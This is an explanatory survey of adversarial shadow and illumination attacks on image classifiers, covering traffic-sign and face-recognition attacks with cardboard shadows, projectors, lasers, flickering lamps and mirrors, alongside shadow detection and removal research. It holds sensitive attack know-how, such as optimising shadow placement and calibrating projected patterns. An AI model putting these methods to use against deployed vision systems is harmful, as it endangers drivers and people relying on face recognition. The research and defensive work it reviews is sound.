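# Adversarial Shadows and Illumination Attacks, and the Role of Shadow Detection and Removal

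## What a shadow does to an image, and what makes it adversarial

Adversarial shadows and illumination attacks cause an image-recognition system to make mistakes by changing the light in a scene. The attacker does not alter the camera, the software or the object itself. Some attacks need only a piece of cardboard between the sun and a road sign, while others need a projector or a laser. Light suits these attacks because it is everywhere, is hard to control and usually looks natural, as *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes in its overview of the field. Most published attacks target narrow tasks, above all traffic-sign recognition.

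### Light times surface

The value that a camera records at a point depends on how much light arrives there (the illumination) and on what share of that light the surface sends back (the reflectance). White paint has a high reflectance and asphalt a low one. In the simplest model the two multiply:

pixel value = illumination × reflectance

The model comes from Retinex theory, an account of human colour vision, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning*, build their description of shadows on it. A shadow adds one more factor, *s*, which acts on the illumination only:

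shadowed pixel value = *s* × illumination × reflectance

Where the surface is fully lit, *s* equals 1. In shadow, *s* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from point to point. The reflectance stays the same, since the paint on a sign does not change when a cloud passes.

The size of *s* follows from where the light comes from. Le and Samaras (2020), in *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal*, separate direct light, which travels straight from the sun or a lamp, from ambient light, which reaches the surface from the sky and from everything nearby that reflects. An object that casts a shadow blocks the direct light and some of the ambient light. If *a* is the fraction of ambient light that still gets through, a lit point has the value (direct + ambient) × reflectance, and the same point in shadow has the value *a* × ambient × reflectance. Divide the shadowed value by the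 lit value and the reflectance cancels:

*s* = *a* × ambient / (direct + ambient)

Suppose a surface receives 75 units of direct sunlight and 25 of ambient light, and a board blocks all the sunlight and a fifth of the ambient light. That leaves 20 of the 100 units, so *s* is 0.2. The formula also implies that an attacker can't make the shadow fully black, because even an opaque board leaves some ambient light. Under a heavy overcast there is hardly any direct light to block, so a board darkens the surface only if it hides much of the sky.

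All this applies to the umbra, the core of the shadow, where the object blocks the whole light source. The penumbra is the soft edge around the umbra, where the object blocks only part of the source and *s* rises gradually back to 1. The sun spans about half a degree of sky, so the soft edge is roughly one centimetre wide when a board is one metre from a sign, and nearly ten centimetres wide when the board is ten metres away. Shadow attacks use cast shadows, which fall on the background of a scene. Guo and colleagues also distinguish these from self shadows, which lie on the object that blocks the light.

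### Why outdoor shadows are slightly blue

A shadow changes a surface's hue as well as its brightness when direct and ambient light differ in colour, as they do outdoors. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering, so skylight contains every colour but has more of its energy at the blue and violet end than sunlight does. *What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?* (2026) works through the spectrum. A shaded surface still receives skylight but not direct sunlight, so its colour shifts toward blue.

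In *Quantifying spatial, temporal, angular and spectral structure of effective daylight*, Yu, Wijntjes and colleagues (2022) measured how shade shifts the colour of daylight. In each of 24 sunny scenes around a Dutch university campus, they took one reading in the sun and one in the shade within the same minute. Averaged over all directions, the colour temperature, which is higher for bluer light, was 1,821 K higher in the shade than in the sun. The standard deviation was 1,232 K, so the size of the shift depends a good deal on the scene.

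Researchers often convert images to the LAB colour space to handle lightness and colour separately. Ordinary image files store a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and a shadow lowers all three. LAB has one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A, from green to red, and B, from blue to yellow), so a shadow mostly changes L.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the shadow attack on traffic signs in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. To measure how shadows affect the L, A and B channels, they took 400 photographs from SBU, a public collection for training shadow detectors, and divided each channel's mean value inside the shadows by its mean outside. The ratio was 0.43 for L, 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. They therefore simulate a shadow by multiplying L by a shadow coefficient, *k*, and leaving A and B unchanged.

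That is a fair approximation, with two weaknesses. One is that the simulation leaves out the small shift towards blue that skylight should cause, which appears in the B channel. Elsewhere the paper sets a cut-off of 120 for L, which only makes sense on the 0-to-255 scale common in image software, where a neutral colour has a B value of 128. On that scale, a B ratio of 0.90 moves a neutral surface about 13 steps towards blue.

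The other is that *k* is not the physical factor *s*. L follows roughly the cube root of the light, to match human perception, so a *k* of 0.43 leaves much less than 43% of the light. Under the standard LAB formula, it leaves about 13% of the light from a white surface and about 27% from a dark surface that reflects 5% of the light it receives. A real shadow dims both by the same proportion. The simulated shadows can still be useful, but they only approximate real ones.

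### Two surfaces, one pixel value

Photographers use a test card with a grey side that reflects 18% of the light and a white side that reflects 90%. Two such cards lie side by side, one with its grey side in full sun and the other with its white side in the shadow from the example above, where *s* is 0.2.

| Patch | Light arriving | Reflectance | Light sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, in full light | 100 | 0.18 | 18 |
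| White, in shadow | 20 | 0.90 | 18 |

Both patches reflect 18 units of light to the camera, so their pixels have the same value, and it is impossible to determine which card is white from the brightness of a single pixel. Each pixel gives one equation with two unknowns, illumination and reflectance, and infinitely many pairs of values solve it.

People rarely notice the problem because a scene holds other evidence: the faint blue cast, the soft edge, texture that continues across the boundary, and the shape of whatever blocks the light. Software has to use that evidence too. *Shadow Detection* (Sanin, Sanderson and Lovell, 2012) surveyed a decade of methods for finding moving shadows in video and found none that relied mainly on brightness to separate shadows from objects. Brightness was used as a first filter to discard regions that could not be shadow.

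The same ambiguity affects sign classifiers, because the edge of a shadow across a white sign can produce the same step in pixel values as the edge of a grey painted stroke. Testing is needed to determine whether a given classifier then misclassifies the sign.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, a picture of a US speed-limit-25 sign with a triangular shadow across it is adversarial if someone chose the triangle to mislead a classifier and the classifier now outputs "speed limit 35". Many definitions also require that people not notice the alteration, as do Zhong and colleagues. Taken literally, a triangle with less than half the lightness of its surroundings fails that condition, but the attacker is protected because a shadow on a road sign looks ordinary.

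How the attacker finds the triangle depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the output. Someone who downloads an open-source sign classifier has this access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Zhong and colleagues used a black-box attack, trying shadows in different places and watching the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

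In an intermediate case, an attacker trains a substitute classifier, computes a shadow against it, and hopes that the same shadow also fools the model in the car. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, counts the use of such substitutes as a black-box method, whereas *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on stickers for traffic signs, reports that these transfer attacks are commonly called "gray-box". So "black-box" in a paper's title can mean quite different amounts of access.

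A digital test runs the model on edited image files, such as a photograph of a sign with a computed shadow added. A physical test uses a camera to film a real, altered scene, such as a sign with cardboard in front of it. Digital attacks assume the attacker can modify the model's input, which is difficult outside the laboratory, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out.

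Attacks can also be less effective in the physical world than in digital tests. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested adversarial images after printing and scanning them. Compared with the digital test, robustness rose by 4 percentage points against APGD, a white-box attack, and by 39.6 points against Square Attack, a black-box method, so printing and scanning removed much of Square Attack's effect. Those perturbations were slight changes to pixel values. A shadow is a large, plain shape and should survive a camera better, but that still needs a physical test.

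Expectation over transformation is the usual way to prepare an attack for the physical world. A triangle computed for one frontal photograph may stop working when the car is further away or the sun is a little weaker. The attacker therefore simulates many viewing conditions and looks for the triangle that works best on average. With *V* for the corners of the triangle and *t* for a randomly drawn change in viewing conditions, the search is for the

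*V* that minimises the average, over *t*, of the model's confidence in the true label on the image *t*(shadowed sign)

Zhong and colleagues, who credit the method to Anish Athalye and co-workers, draw *t* from a mix of lower resolution, changed brightness, changed perspective and motion blur. They also vary *k* at random, because nobody can predict exactly how dark the real shadow will be. They replace the full average with the mean over ten transformed copies and the original, so testing each candidate triangle takes eleven runs of the classifier. A shadow that does well on average can still fail in a particular view, and the averaging does not prepare it for conditions missing from the simulated mix.

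The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, but papers calculate it differently. In their digital tests, Zhong and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the total number in the test set. If a classifier misreads 10 of 1,000 signs both before and after the attack, those 10 count as successes. In their physical tests, they divide the number of misclassified video frames by the total number of frames. A 220-frame film of one sign therefore gives 220 results, which are far from independent because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. "Robustness" in the same paper is one minus the success rate.

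Adversarial training is a defence that trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. For example, the shadowed picture of the speed-limit-25 sign goes into the training set, still labelled 25. Ideally, the trainer computes the most harmful shadow for every picture in every round, but that is slow, so Zhong and colleagues used random shadows instead.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. For example, if an engineer puts a shadow-removal program in front of the sign classifier, an adaptive attacker runs every candidate shadow through the same program and keeps one that still causes an error. Attacks designed for the undefended model are a much easier test of a defence. Zhong and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers with a partly adaptive attack. They reran their search to fit the shadows to the new models but kept the search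 method unchanged.

### Natural, placed and painted shadows

Three different things go by the name of a harmful shadow, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted as evidence about another.

Natural shadows can cause unintended errors, which are failures of reliability. In a surveillance example from Sanin and colleagues, shadows merge several people into a single blob, and the tracking software loses one of them. On roads, shadows can break up the visible lane markings and make lane-detection software miss them, according to *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026).

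A placed shadow is a real shadow that an attacker has arranged, with cardboard or a canopy. It may be identical, pixel for pixel, to the shadow of a branch, but the attacker chooses where it falls, and can test hundreds of positions on a computer before building the one that most misleads the classifier. A high success rate for placed shadows is therefore not a measure of how often ordinary shadows mislead the same classifier, which could be seldom.

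A painted shadow exists only in an image file. Software selects a triangle and multiplies L by *k* inside it. The shadow has a perfectly sharp edge, one uniform coefficient and no blue cast, and it sits exactly where the program put it. If the classifier fails, that shows that it fails on those pixel values, but not that a board in sunlight could produce them or values close enough to cause the same failure.

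Most of the painted shadows in this literature were added to images from two datasets. LISA contains photographs of 47 classes of US road sign, and Zhong and colleagues used the 16 with the most images. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 classes of German road sign.

Both collections already include signs in natural shadow or very poor light. Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign's average L value was below 120, since painting a shadow onto an already dark sign makes little sense. Their digital success rates therefore apply only to reasonably well-lit signs.

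## How shadows are detected and removed

Shadow detection marks which pixels of an image lie in shadow, and shadow removal estimates how those pixels would look in full light. Both are difficult because a single pixel value cannot distinguish grey paint in the sun from white paint in the shade. To tell such cases apart, the earliest methods used the colour of the light, later ones used other parts of the same image, and current ones are trained on thousands of labelled photographs.

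### Cancelling the light

In the 2000s Graham Finlayson and colleagues developed the illumination-invariant image, a greyscale picture in which a surface has the same value in sun and shade.

The method starts with colour ratios. Dividing a pixel's red value by its green value cancels anything that dims both equally, so the ratio depends only on the paint and on the colour of the light. Taking logarithms then separates these two influences into a sum. Assume that the light has the spectrum of a glowing body at temperature *T*, as daylight roughly does, and that each sensor in the camera responds to a single wavelength. For sensors at 610, 540 and 450 nanometres, physics gives

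log(red/green) = a constant for the paint + 3,058/*T*

log(blue/green) = another constant for the paint − 5,329/*T*

Going from sunlight at 5,500 K to shade at 7,300 K, about the average difference that Yu and colleagues measured, lowers the first logarithm by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.24 for every paint. Multiplying the first logarithm by 1.74 and adding the second therefore cancels the effect of the colour temperature, *T*. On a graph with the two logarithms as axes, this projects every colour along the direction in which the lighting moves it.

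The factor 1.74 is specific to this imaginary camera, and a real camera needs its own. Finlayson's group found a camera's factor by photographing coloured patches under different daylight. They later computed it from a single image by trying every direction and keeping the one that gave the histogram the lowest entropy. In the right direction, the sunlit and shaded pixels of each surface have the same value, so the histogram has a few sharp peaks.

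An edge that appears in the photograph but not in the invariant image is probably a shadow edge. To remove the shadow, the software sets the brightness change across that edge to zero and rebuilds the picture from the remaining changes. Guo and colleagues note that such methods must locate shadow edges very accurately and that they leave visible traces along those edges in real scenes.

Invariant images also rely on demanding assumptions about the camera. According to *A+D Net* (Le, Yago Vicente and colleagues, 2017), they work well only for high-quality photographs from cameras with narrowband sensors. Consumer cameras respond to broad, overlapping bands of wavelengths, process the values non-linearly and compress the result.

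A more basic difficulty with road signs is that black, grey and white paint have nearly the same colour ratios, so the digits on a black-and-white speed-limit sign disappear from the invariant image along with the shadow. A program that relied on this test alone would mistake the digits' edges for shadow edges and erase the digits.

### Comparing regions of the same picture

In 2011, Ruiqi Guo, Qieyun Dai and Derek Hoiem took a different approach and compared regions of an image with each other. A dark patch of pavement is hard to identify as a shadow on its own, but much easier next to a bright patch with the same texture.

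One shadow detection program divides the picture into regions. One classifier scores each region by its colour and texture. Another compares pairs of regions and estimates whether they are the same material and, if so, whether they receive the same light. If two regions look like the same asphalt in different light, for example, the darker one is probably in shadow. The program then searches for the set of labels, shadow or lit, that best fits all these scores.

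To remove the shadow, they used a lighting model that Le and colleagues later adopted. It multiplies each shadowed pixel by

(direct + ambient) / (*v* × direct + ambient)

where *v* is the share of direct light that still reaches the point. With 75 units of direct and 25 of ambient light, the factor is 4 in the core of the shadow, where *v* is 0, and 1.6 halfway through the soft edge, where *v* is 0.5. The model ignores the ambient light that the object blocks, but this matters little if the program estimates the brightness ratio from a matched pair of regions, because the measured ratio includes that loss.

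The method depends on finding a lit region of the same material as the shadowed one. If a triangle of shadow falls on a white sign, the method can use the rest of the white background, but it has no lit area to match when the whole sign is in shadow.

### Training on pairs of photographs

Neural networks replaced these hand-built rules once researchers had enough labelled images. Three collections recur throughout the literature:

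| Dataset | Main use | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | Detection | About 4,090 training and 638 test photographs, with shadow masks |
| ISTD | Detection and removal | 1,330 training and 540 test sets from 135 scenes, each with a shadowed image, a shadow-free image and a mask |
| SRD | Removal | 3,088 pairs of shadowed and shadow-free images; other researchers added masks later |

The shadow masks in the SBU dataset contain errors. *Unveiling Deep Shadows* (Hu, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark of the field, reports that people outlined the shadows roughly and a program refined the outlines. A later version, SBU-Refine, has a test set that people relabelled by hand.

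ISTD and SRD have a narrower range of shadows than real streets do. *NTIRE 2025 Image Shadow Removal Challenge Report* (Vasluianu, Seizinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how photographers took each pair of pictures in sunlight, first with an object outside the frame casting a shadow, then with the object moved away. The surfaces are flat, since an uneven one would still shade itself in the "shadow-free" picture. The sunlight sometimes changed between the two shots, so the colours do not always match, and ISTD+ is a version of ISTD with corrected colours. The narrow set-up is partly an advantage for research on sign attacks, because a board that shades a road sign also stands outside the picture, blocks direct sun and darkens a flat surface.

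Jifeng Wang, Xiang Li and Jian Yang published the ISTD dataset in 2018 together with ST-CGAN, a network that learns to detect and remove shadows at the same time. ST-CGAN consists of two conditional generative adversarial networks in sequence. In each, a generator produces an output from an input image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's outputs from real examples, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The first generator produces a shadow mask from the photograph. The second uses the photograph and the mask to produce a shadow-free image. Because the second generator depends on the first, training it to reduce errors in the final image also improves the mask.

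### Relighting with a formula

The second generator of ST-CGAN can output any colour for any pixel, so nothing ties its output to the physics of shadows. Le and Samaras restricted the output with a formula, which they first published in *Shadow Removal via Shadow Image Decomposition* (2019). It brightens the whole photograph as if every pixel were in the core of the shadow:

relit value = *w* × shadowed value + *b*

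It then mixes the relit photograph with the original, using a weight α that differs from pixel to pixel:

shadow-free value = α × relit value + (1 − α) × shadowed value

The shadow matte is the map of these weights. α is 1 in the core of the shadow, 0 on lit ground, and between 0 and 1 in the soft edge.

The same white test card has a value of 90 in full light. In the core of the shadow, only a fifth of the light arrives, so the card's value is 18. Relighting with *w* = 5 and *b* = 0 restores the correct value of 90. In the soft edge, a pixel that receives 60% of the light has a value of 54, and the same formula gives 270, three times the correct value. Mixing the relit and original pictures with α = 1/6 fixes this, because each contributes 45, for a total of 90. During training, the system can calculate the right α for each pixel because it has both photographs.

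Given a new photograph and a shadow mask, the network SP-Net predicts *w* and *b*. A second network, M-Net, predicts α from the photograph, the mask and the relit picture. The mask has to come from a separate detector, and Hu and colleagues note that Le and Samaras used an existing detector for their tests.

The formula can only brighten what is already in the image, so the system can't easily invent detail. It also assumes that one *w* and one *b* fit the whole shadow. Where the shadow varies in darkness, for example because a wall reflects light into one corner, the matte has to account for the variation.

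ShadowFormer, a 2023 network by Lanqing Guo and co-workers, also takes the mask as an input but has no explicit lighting formula. It is a transformer, a type of network that divides its input into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch. ShadowFormer uses the mask to adjust these weights so that a shadowed patch draws more on lit patches with similar content, which supply the colour and brightness it should have. This resembles the pairing of regions in the 2011 method, except that ShadowFormer learns from examples which patches to compare.

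### How well removal works

The usual error measure for shadow removal is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It compares the output with the real shadow-free photograph:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

On the 0-to-255 scale, a PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 25 levels, and 35 dB to about 4.5. Many papers also report the root-mean-square error, usually in LAB colour space. Two other measures are designed to match human judgement better. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a trained image network's responses to the two images, and lower scores are better.

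The best networks now reach about 35 dB on ISTD+. In *Winner of CVPR2026 NTIRE Challenge on Image Shadow Removal*, Beltrame, Salzinger and colleagues (2026) list 35.46 dB for ShadowFormer and 35.72 dB for HomoFormer, a later transformer, both of which were given the dataset's own masks. Their own network, which needs no mask, reached 34.24 dB. A car or a surveillance camera has no perfect mask, so the ShadowFormer and HomoFormer scores are too optimistic for a system that must detect the shadow first.

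Progress on these older datasets has slowed. On SRD, *DeshadowMamba* (2025) improved on HomoFormer, the second-best method in its comparison, by 0.57 dB, or about 6% less error.

Harder images give much lower scores. The NTIRE challenge, an annual image restoration competition, uses pairs of photographs of cluttered objects, one lit from one direction by a studio lamp and the other lit by large, soft lights. Many of the objects cast shadows on themselves as well as on their surroundings. Vasluianu and colleagues report that X-Shadow won in 2025 with 25.34 dB on 75 test images. Beltrame and colleagues won in 2026 with 26.68 dB by averaging five versions of their network, but the test set was new, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

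The 2025 organisers also asked imaging experts, including professional photographers, to rate the outputs for ten difficult images on a scale of 1 to 10, where 3 represented an unprocessed shadow image. X-Shadow averaged 8.75. ACVLab had the highest PSNR, 25.90 dB, but a rating of only 8.10. So the output closest to the reference in pixel values is not always the one people prefer. It may not be the best for a sign classifier either, and none of these measures tests that.

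The kind of error matters too. Guo and colleagues describe three common faults: a visible trace along the former shadow edge, colours that do not match the lit surroundings, and distorted shapes or textures. A faint line across a sign lowers PSNR very little because it covers few pixels, but a classifier could still treat it as part of a digit.

A removal network can fail badly on images unlike its training set. Beltrame and colleagues tested their network, trained on studio photographs, on ISTD+ without further training. It scored 18.44 dB, a typical error of about 30 levels, compared with 5 after training on ISTD+. On drone photographs, it scored 15.45 dB before further training and 24.60 dB after. They attribute the poor result on ISTD+ mainly to the dataset's lack of self-shadows. The lighting may also have contributed, because a network that has learned to reproduce soft studio lighting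 could change lit parts of an outdoor photograph that should stay unchanged.

A shadow-removal network placed in front of a sign classifier would have to work on every street and in every kind of weather, and training pairs for all these conditions are hard to collect. Researchers have also attacked removal networks directly by adding computed noise to the input.

### A+D Net: practising on weakened shadows

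Training a shadow detector requires only shadow masks as labels, but people have to draw them, and the SBU dataset's few thousand images are a small collection for deep learning. A+D Net makes better use of these images by creating, during training, versions of each one in which the shadows are harder to detect.

A+D Net has two parts. The attenuator, A-Net, receives a photograph and its correct shadow mask and brightens the shadow to make it harder to recognise. The detector, D-Net, learns to find the shadow in both the original and the altered photograph. As D-Net improves, A-Net has to produce subtler shadows to evade detection, and these become D-Net's next training examples.

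Without constraints, A-Net could hide a shadow by painting arbitrary colours over it. To prevent this, its training objective combines a reward for shadows that D-Net misses with penalties for changes outside the mask and uneven brightening inside it. The penalty for uneven brightening is based on physics, because extra light should multiply all the pixels in a shadow by about the same factor.

A-Net could also remove the shadow completely, and D-Net would then have to mark a shadow that no longer exists. To prevent this, the program compares a strip just outside the shadow's boundary with a strip just inside it. If the outer strip is no more than 5% brighter on average, the program does not train D-Net on that image. At the fiftieth round of training, this rule excluded about 6% of the altered images.

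The standard measure of detection error is the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the percentage of shadow pixels the detector misses and the percentage of lit pixels it marks as shadow. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most pixels in most photographs are lit. If shadow covers 10% of an image, a detector that marks nothing as shadow is 90% accurate, but its BER is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

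On SBU, training with A-Net reduced D-Net's BER from 8.8 to 5.4. On UCF, a smaller collection with many dark objects, the BER fell from 11.8 to 9.4, although neither network had trained on UCF. The improvement on UCF depended on the physical constraint. When Le and colleagues removed both the constraint and the 5% rule, the BER rose to 13.6, higher than the 11.8 achieved without altered images. Removing only the 5% rule raised it to 9.9.

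Le and colleagues present this training as a way to make detectors more resistant to adversarial conditions, but they measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, not on images from an attacker. A-Net also only makes existing shadows fainter, whereas an attack on a road sign adds a new shadow.

### How well detection works

Detectors have improved greatly on the standard tests. *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a balanced error rate (BER) of 25.03 on SBU for the 2011 paired-regions method, which misses 36% of the shadow pixels, and 2.43 for the paper's own detector, SVL. On ISTD, SVL scores 0.91, slightly worse than the 0.86 of ShadowAdapter, a 2025 detector.

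Part of that improvement may be specific to SBU. Hu and colleagues retrained eight detectors under the same conditions and tested them on the hand-corrected masks of SBU-Refine. At their larger image size, 512 by 512 pixels, the BER ranged from 4.86 to 7.52. DSDNet, from 2019, did better than all three detectors from 2021. Hu and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that newer methods had overfitted to the original SBU, which would include its labelling mistakes.

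They then ran the same detectors on SRD without further training, and the BER rose to between 7.65 and 12.71. Most of the increase came from missed shadows. The best detector, SDDNet, missed 6.4% of shadow pixels on SBU-Refine and 10.0% on SRD. The masks are still usable for many purposes, but a removal network that relies on them will leave about a tenth of the shadow in place.

### Intensity bias

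Detectors also rely too much on brightness, a more systematic error that Lei Zhu and colleagues named intensity bias in 2021. As a result, they mistake dark surfaces for shadow and bright patches inside a shadow for lit areas.

A detector that marks the darker of two surfaces as shadow can make both mistakes on the same road. In the lighting of the earlier example, sunlit asphalt that reflects 10% of the light has a value of 10, while a white road marking in shadow has a value of 18, so the detector would mark the asphalt as shadow and miss the shadow on the marking.

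Zhu and colleagues designed FDRNet to reduce shadow detectors' over-reliance on brightness. During training, they change the brightness of the images to separate the network's learned features into those that vary with brightness and those that do not. The network can then give less weight to the features that vary.

Wang and colleagues tested how well detectors handle dark surfaces. They selected the 20% of images in the SBU and UCF datasets with the most dark, unshadowed area, and looked only at the darkest 20% of pixels in each image. The last column below gives the share of unshadowed pixels in this darkest 20% that each detector wrongly marked as shadow.

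| Detector | Year | BER on SBU | BER on UCF | Dark surfaces marked as shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+D Net | 2018 | 5.37 | 9.25 | 15.5% |
| FDRNet | 2021 | 3.04 | 7.28 | 18.7% |
| SwinShadow | 2024 | 2.78 | 5.99 | 11.7% |
| ShadowAdapter | 2025 | 2.80 | 6.24 | 11.6% |
| SVL | 2026 | 2.43 | 5.69 | 7.9% |

FDRNet did worst on this measure of the ten detectors tested, even though it was designed to reduce intensity bias. Its overall error on the same dark pixels is lower than A+D Net's (12.5 against 19.9) because it misses fewer real shadows. But almost half of the dark pixels it marks as shadow are not shadow.

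SVL uses language to help detect shadows. It joins two large networks that other researchers had trained, one for images and one for text, and trains only the part that connects them, which is less than 1% of the whole. This part learns to match regions of the image to phrases about shadows. When Wang and colleagues replaced these phrases with descriptions of dark regions, the BER on UCF rose from 5.69 to 7.62. Irrelevant text raised it only to 6.35. This suggests that the meaning of the words affects the result, and that equating shadow with darkness is worse than using irrelevant text. Even so, about a quarter of the pixels that SVL marked as shadow in the darkest parts of the difficult images were not in shadow.

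The test covers only dark surfaces, so it does not measure how often a detector mistakes a bright patch inside a shadow for lit ground. A later attack on lane detection draws on this other half of intensity bias.

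## Attacks that add light: projectors, lasers, mirrors and sunlight

An attacker can also mislead a classifier by shining light on the target. A patch of light needs no contact with the object, leaves no trace and, unlike a shadow, can have almost any colour. Researchers have tried projectors, laser pointers, flickering lamps, mirrors and infrared torches. The added light must be bright enough to stand out against the existing light, which papers on these attacks call "ambient" even when it includes direct sun.

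If a surface already receives light *E* and the attacker adds *P*, the camera records (*E* + *P*) × reflectance. The patch is therefore brighter than its surroundings by a factor of 1 + *P*/*E*, whatever the paint. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used a projector rated at 3,600 lumens. Spread over one square metre, that is at most 3,600 lux (the unit for light arriving on a surface), which compares with typical outdoor levels as follows:

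| Conditions | Existing light | Lit patch compared with its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct summer sun | 100,000 lux | 1.04 times as bright |
| Open shade under a clear sky | 20,000 lux | 1.18 times |
| Dull, overcast day | 2,000 lux | 2.8 times |
| Street lighting at night | 20 lux | 181 times |

### Computed patterns from a projector

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, projected light onto people's faces so that face-recognition software would mistake them for someone else. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. The attacker needs a photograph of their own face and one of the target's to compute a pattern of light that moves their embedding towards the target's.

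The pattern also has to keep working when the head moves. Nguyen and colleagues considered expectation over transformation too slow for real-time use, so they averaged shifted, turned and rescaled copies of the face into one picture and calculated the error only for that picture and the original. They also calibrated the projector by matching facial landmarks in the two views and by photographing test colours on a white background. Skin reflects colours differently than the background does, so the colour correction can only be approximate.

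Twenty-five volunteers tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson with coloured light on their faces. The attack worked for 23 of them against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, two open-source systems whose weights the attacker knew. Light patterns computed on FaceNet also worked against a commercial system for 15 of the 25. The test was lenient, since one matching image in about 30 seconds of filming counted as success. All the tests took place in a room with fixed lighting, and strong ambient light was one cause of failure. Anyone present would have seen the coloured light, so the method suits an unattended camera better than a staffed border post.

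Gnanasambandam and colleagues dealt with the calibration more thoroughly. They model the camera image as

camera image = *V* × *M*(projector input) + *b*

where *M* is the projector's response curve, *V* describes how each point of the surface returns red, green and blue light, and *b* is the picture under the existing light alone. In each round, the program takes one step of an ordinary digital attack on the camera image and works out which projector input would produce the result. It then clips that input to what the projector can deliver and recalculates the image.

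A projector can only add light, so the attack first lights the whole sign evenly, at 140 on the projector's 0-to-255 scale. The pattern can then reduce the projected light as well as increase it. Suppose the projector responds linearly and, at full power, brightens white paint by 40 levels. The even light adds 22 levels, so the pattern can raise the brightness by another 18 or lower it by 22. On black paint that reflects a tenth as much light, the pattern can change the brightness by only about 2 levels in either direction.

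In their outdoor demonstration, a classifier labelled a real metal stop sign as a speed limit of 30. The attack needs calibration photographs of that sign and either the classifier's weights or a black-box method that works without them. Once the model is ready, one computed pattern is enough, with no further trial and error at the roadside. A passer-by would see an evenly lit sign with some faint texture, but also the beam's glow. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) consider the light that such projections require far from stealthy.

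### Laser pointers

*Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) replaces the computed picture with a single coloured line, defined by its wavelength, angle, position, width and intensity. To find an effective line, the attack makes random changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It restarts several times from new lines to avoid getting stuck. The attacker only needs to see the classifier's confidence scores.

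Simulated beams misled the ResNet50 classifier 95.1% of the time on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals, after an average of 834 queries. Duan and colleagues then reproduced beams with three 5-milliwatt laser pointers. Every attack worked indoors, on a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, and 77.43% worked outdoors.

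The attacker can't choose which wrong label the network gives, but the errors are not random. For instance, the network classified a king snake under a yellow beam as corn, and Duan and colleagues suggest that the beam's colour gives the network a new cue. A bystander would notice a bright streak across the object, but the attacker can reduce this risk by flashing the laser just as the camera takes its picture.

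Adversarial training helped only a little against laser beam attacks. *Code and model for "Adversarial Laser Beam"* (2021) reports that it lowered the attack's success rate from 95.10% to 77.20%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

The laser beam attack was designed for poor light, but a laser can also match daylight if it lights a small enough area. A 5-milliwatt green pointer emits about 3 lumens, or roughly 150,000 lux on a spot 5 mm across. Hu (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, uses spots instead of a line, finds their settings with a genetic algorithm, and claims the first light-based attack to work by day. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) describes a beam by its centre, radius, colour and intensity, and claims better stealth than both the laser line and cast shadows. Stealth is a matter of judgement, but by day a grey triangular shadow on a road sign seems more ordinary than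 a coloured glow.

### Flicker that only the camera records

In 2021, Athena Sayles and co-workers hid the pattern from people by flickering a lamp faster than the eye can follow. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. Rows exposed while the lamp is on come out brighter than the rest.

If a camera reads 1,000 rows in 30 milliseconds and a lamp is repeatedly on for 3 milliseconds and off for 3, the picture shows stripes about 100 rows wide, while a bystander sees a steady lamp. The attacker optimises how the lamp's brightness varies over time, which requires access to the classifier and knowledge of the camera's row timing and exposure. Sayles and co-workers made an ImageNet classifier output labels of their choice.

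The pattern can vary only from row to row, because all the pixels in a row share one exposure. The exposure also has to be short. If each row in the example collected light for 6 milliseconds, it would receive one full cycle of the lamp and the stripes would vanish. But cameras lengthen their exposure in dim surroundings, where the lamp is strongest relative to the existing light.

### Sunlight from a mirror

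In the reflected light attack (*RFLA*), Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) use a mirror to direct sunlight onto the target. A transparent coloured sheet in front of the mirror sets the colour of the patch of light, and a paper cut-out sets its shape. When there is no sun, they use a torch instead.

To decide where the patch should go, the program draws a circle with centre (*x*, *y*) and radius *r* on a photograph of the target. An angle *a* fixes a first corner on the circle, at

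(*x* + *r* sin *a*, *y* + *r* cos *a*)

The point directly opposite is the second corner. These two points give a line, a further angle gives a triangle or a rectangle, and one more gives a pentagon or a hexagon. This always produces a valid shape without extra rules, but it excludes many other shapes. For example, every triangle has a right angle because two of its corners lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

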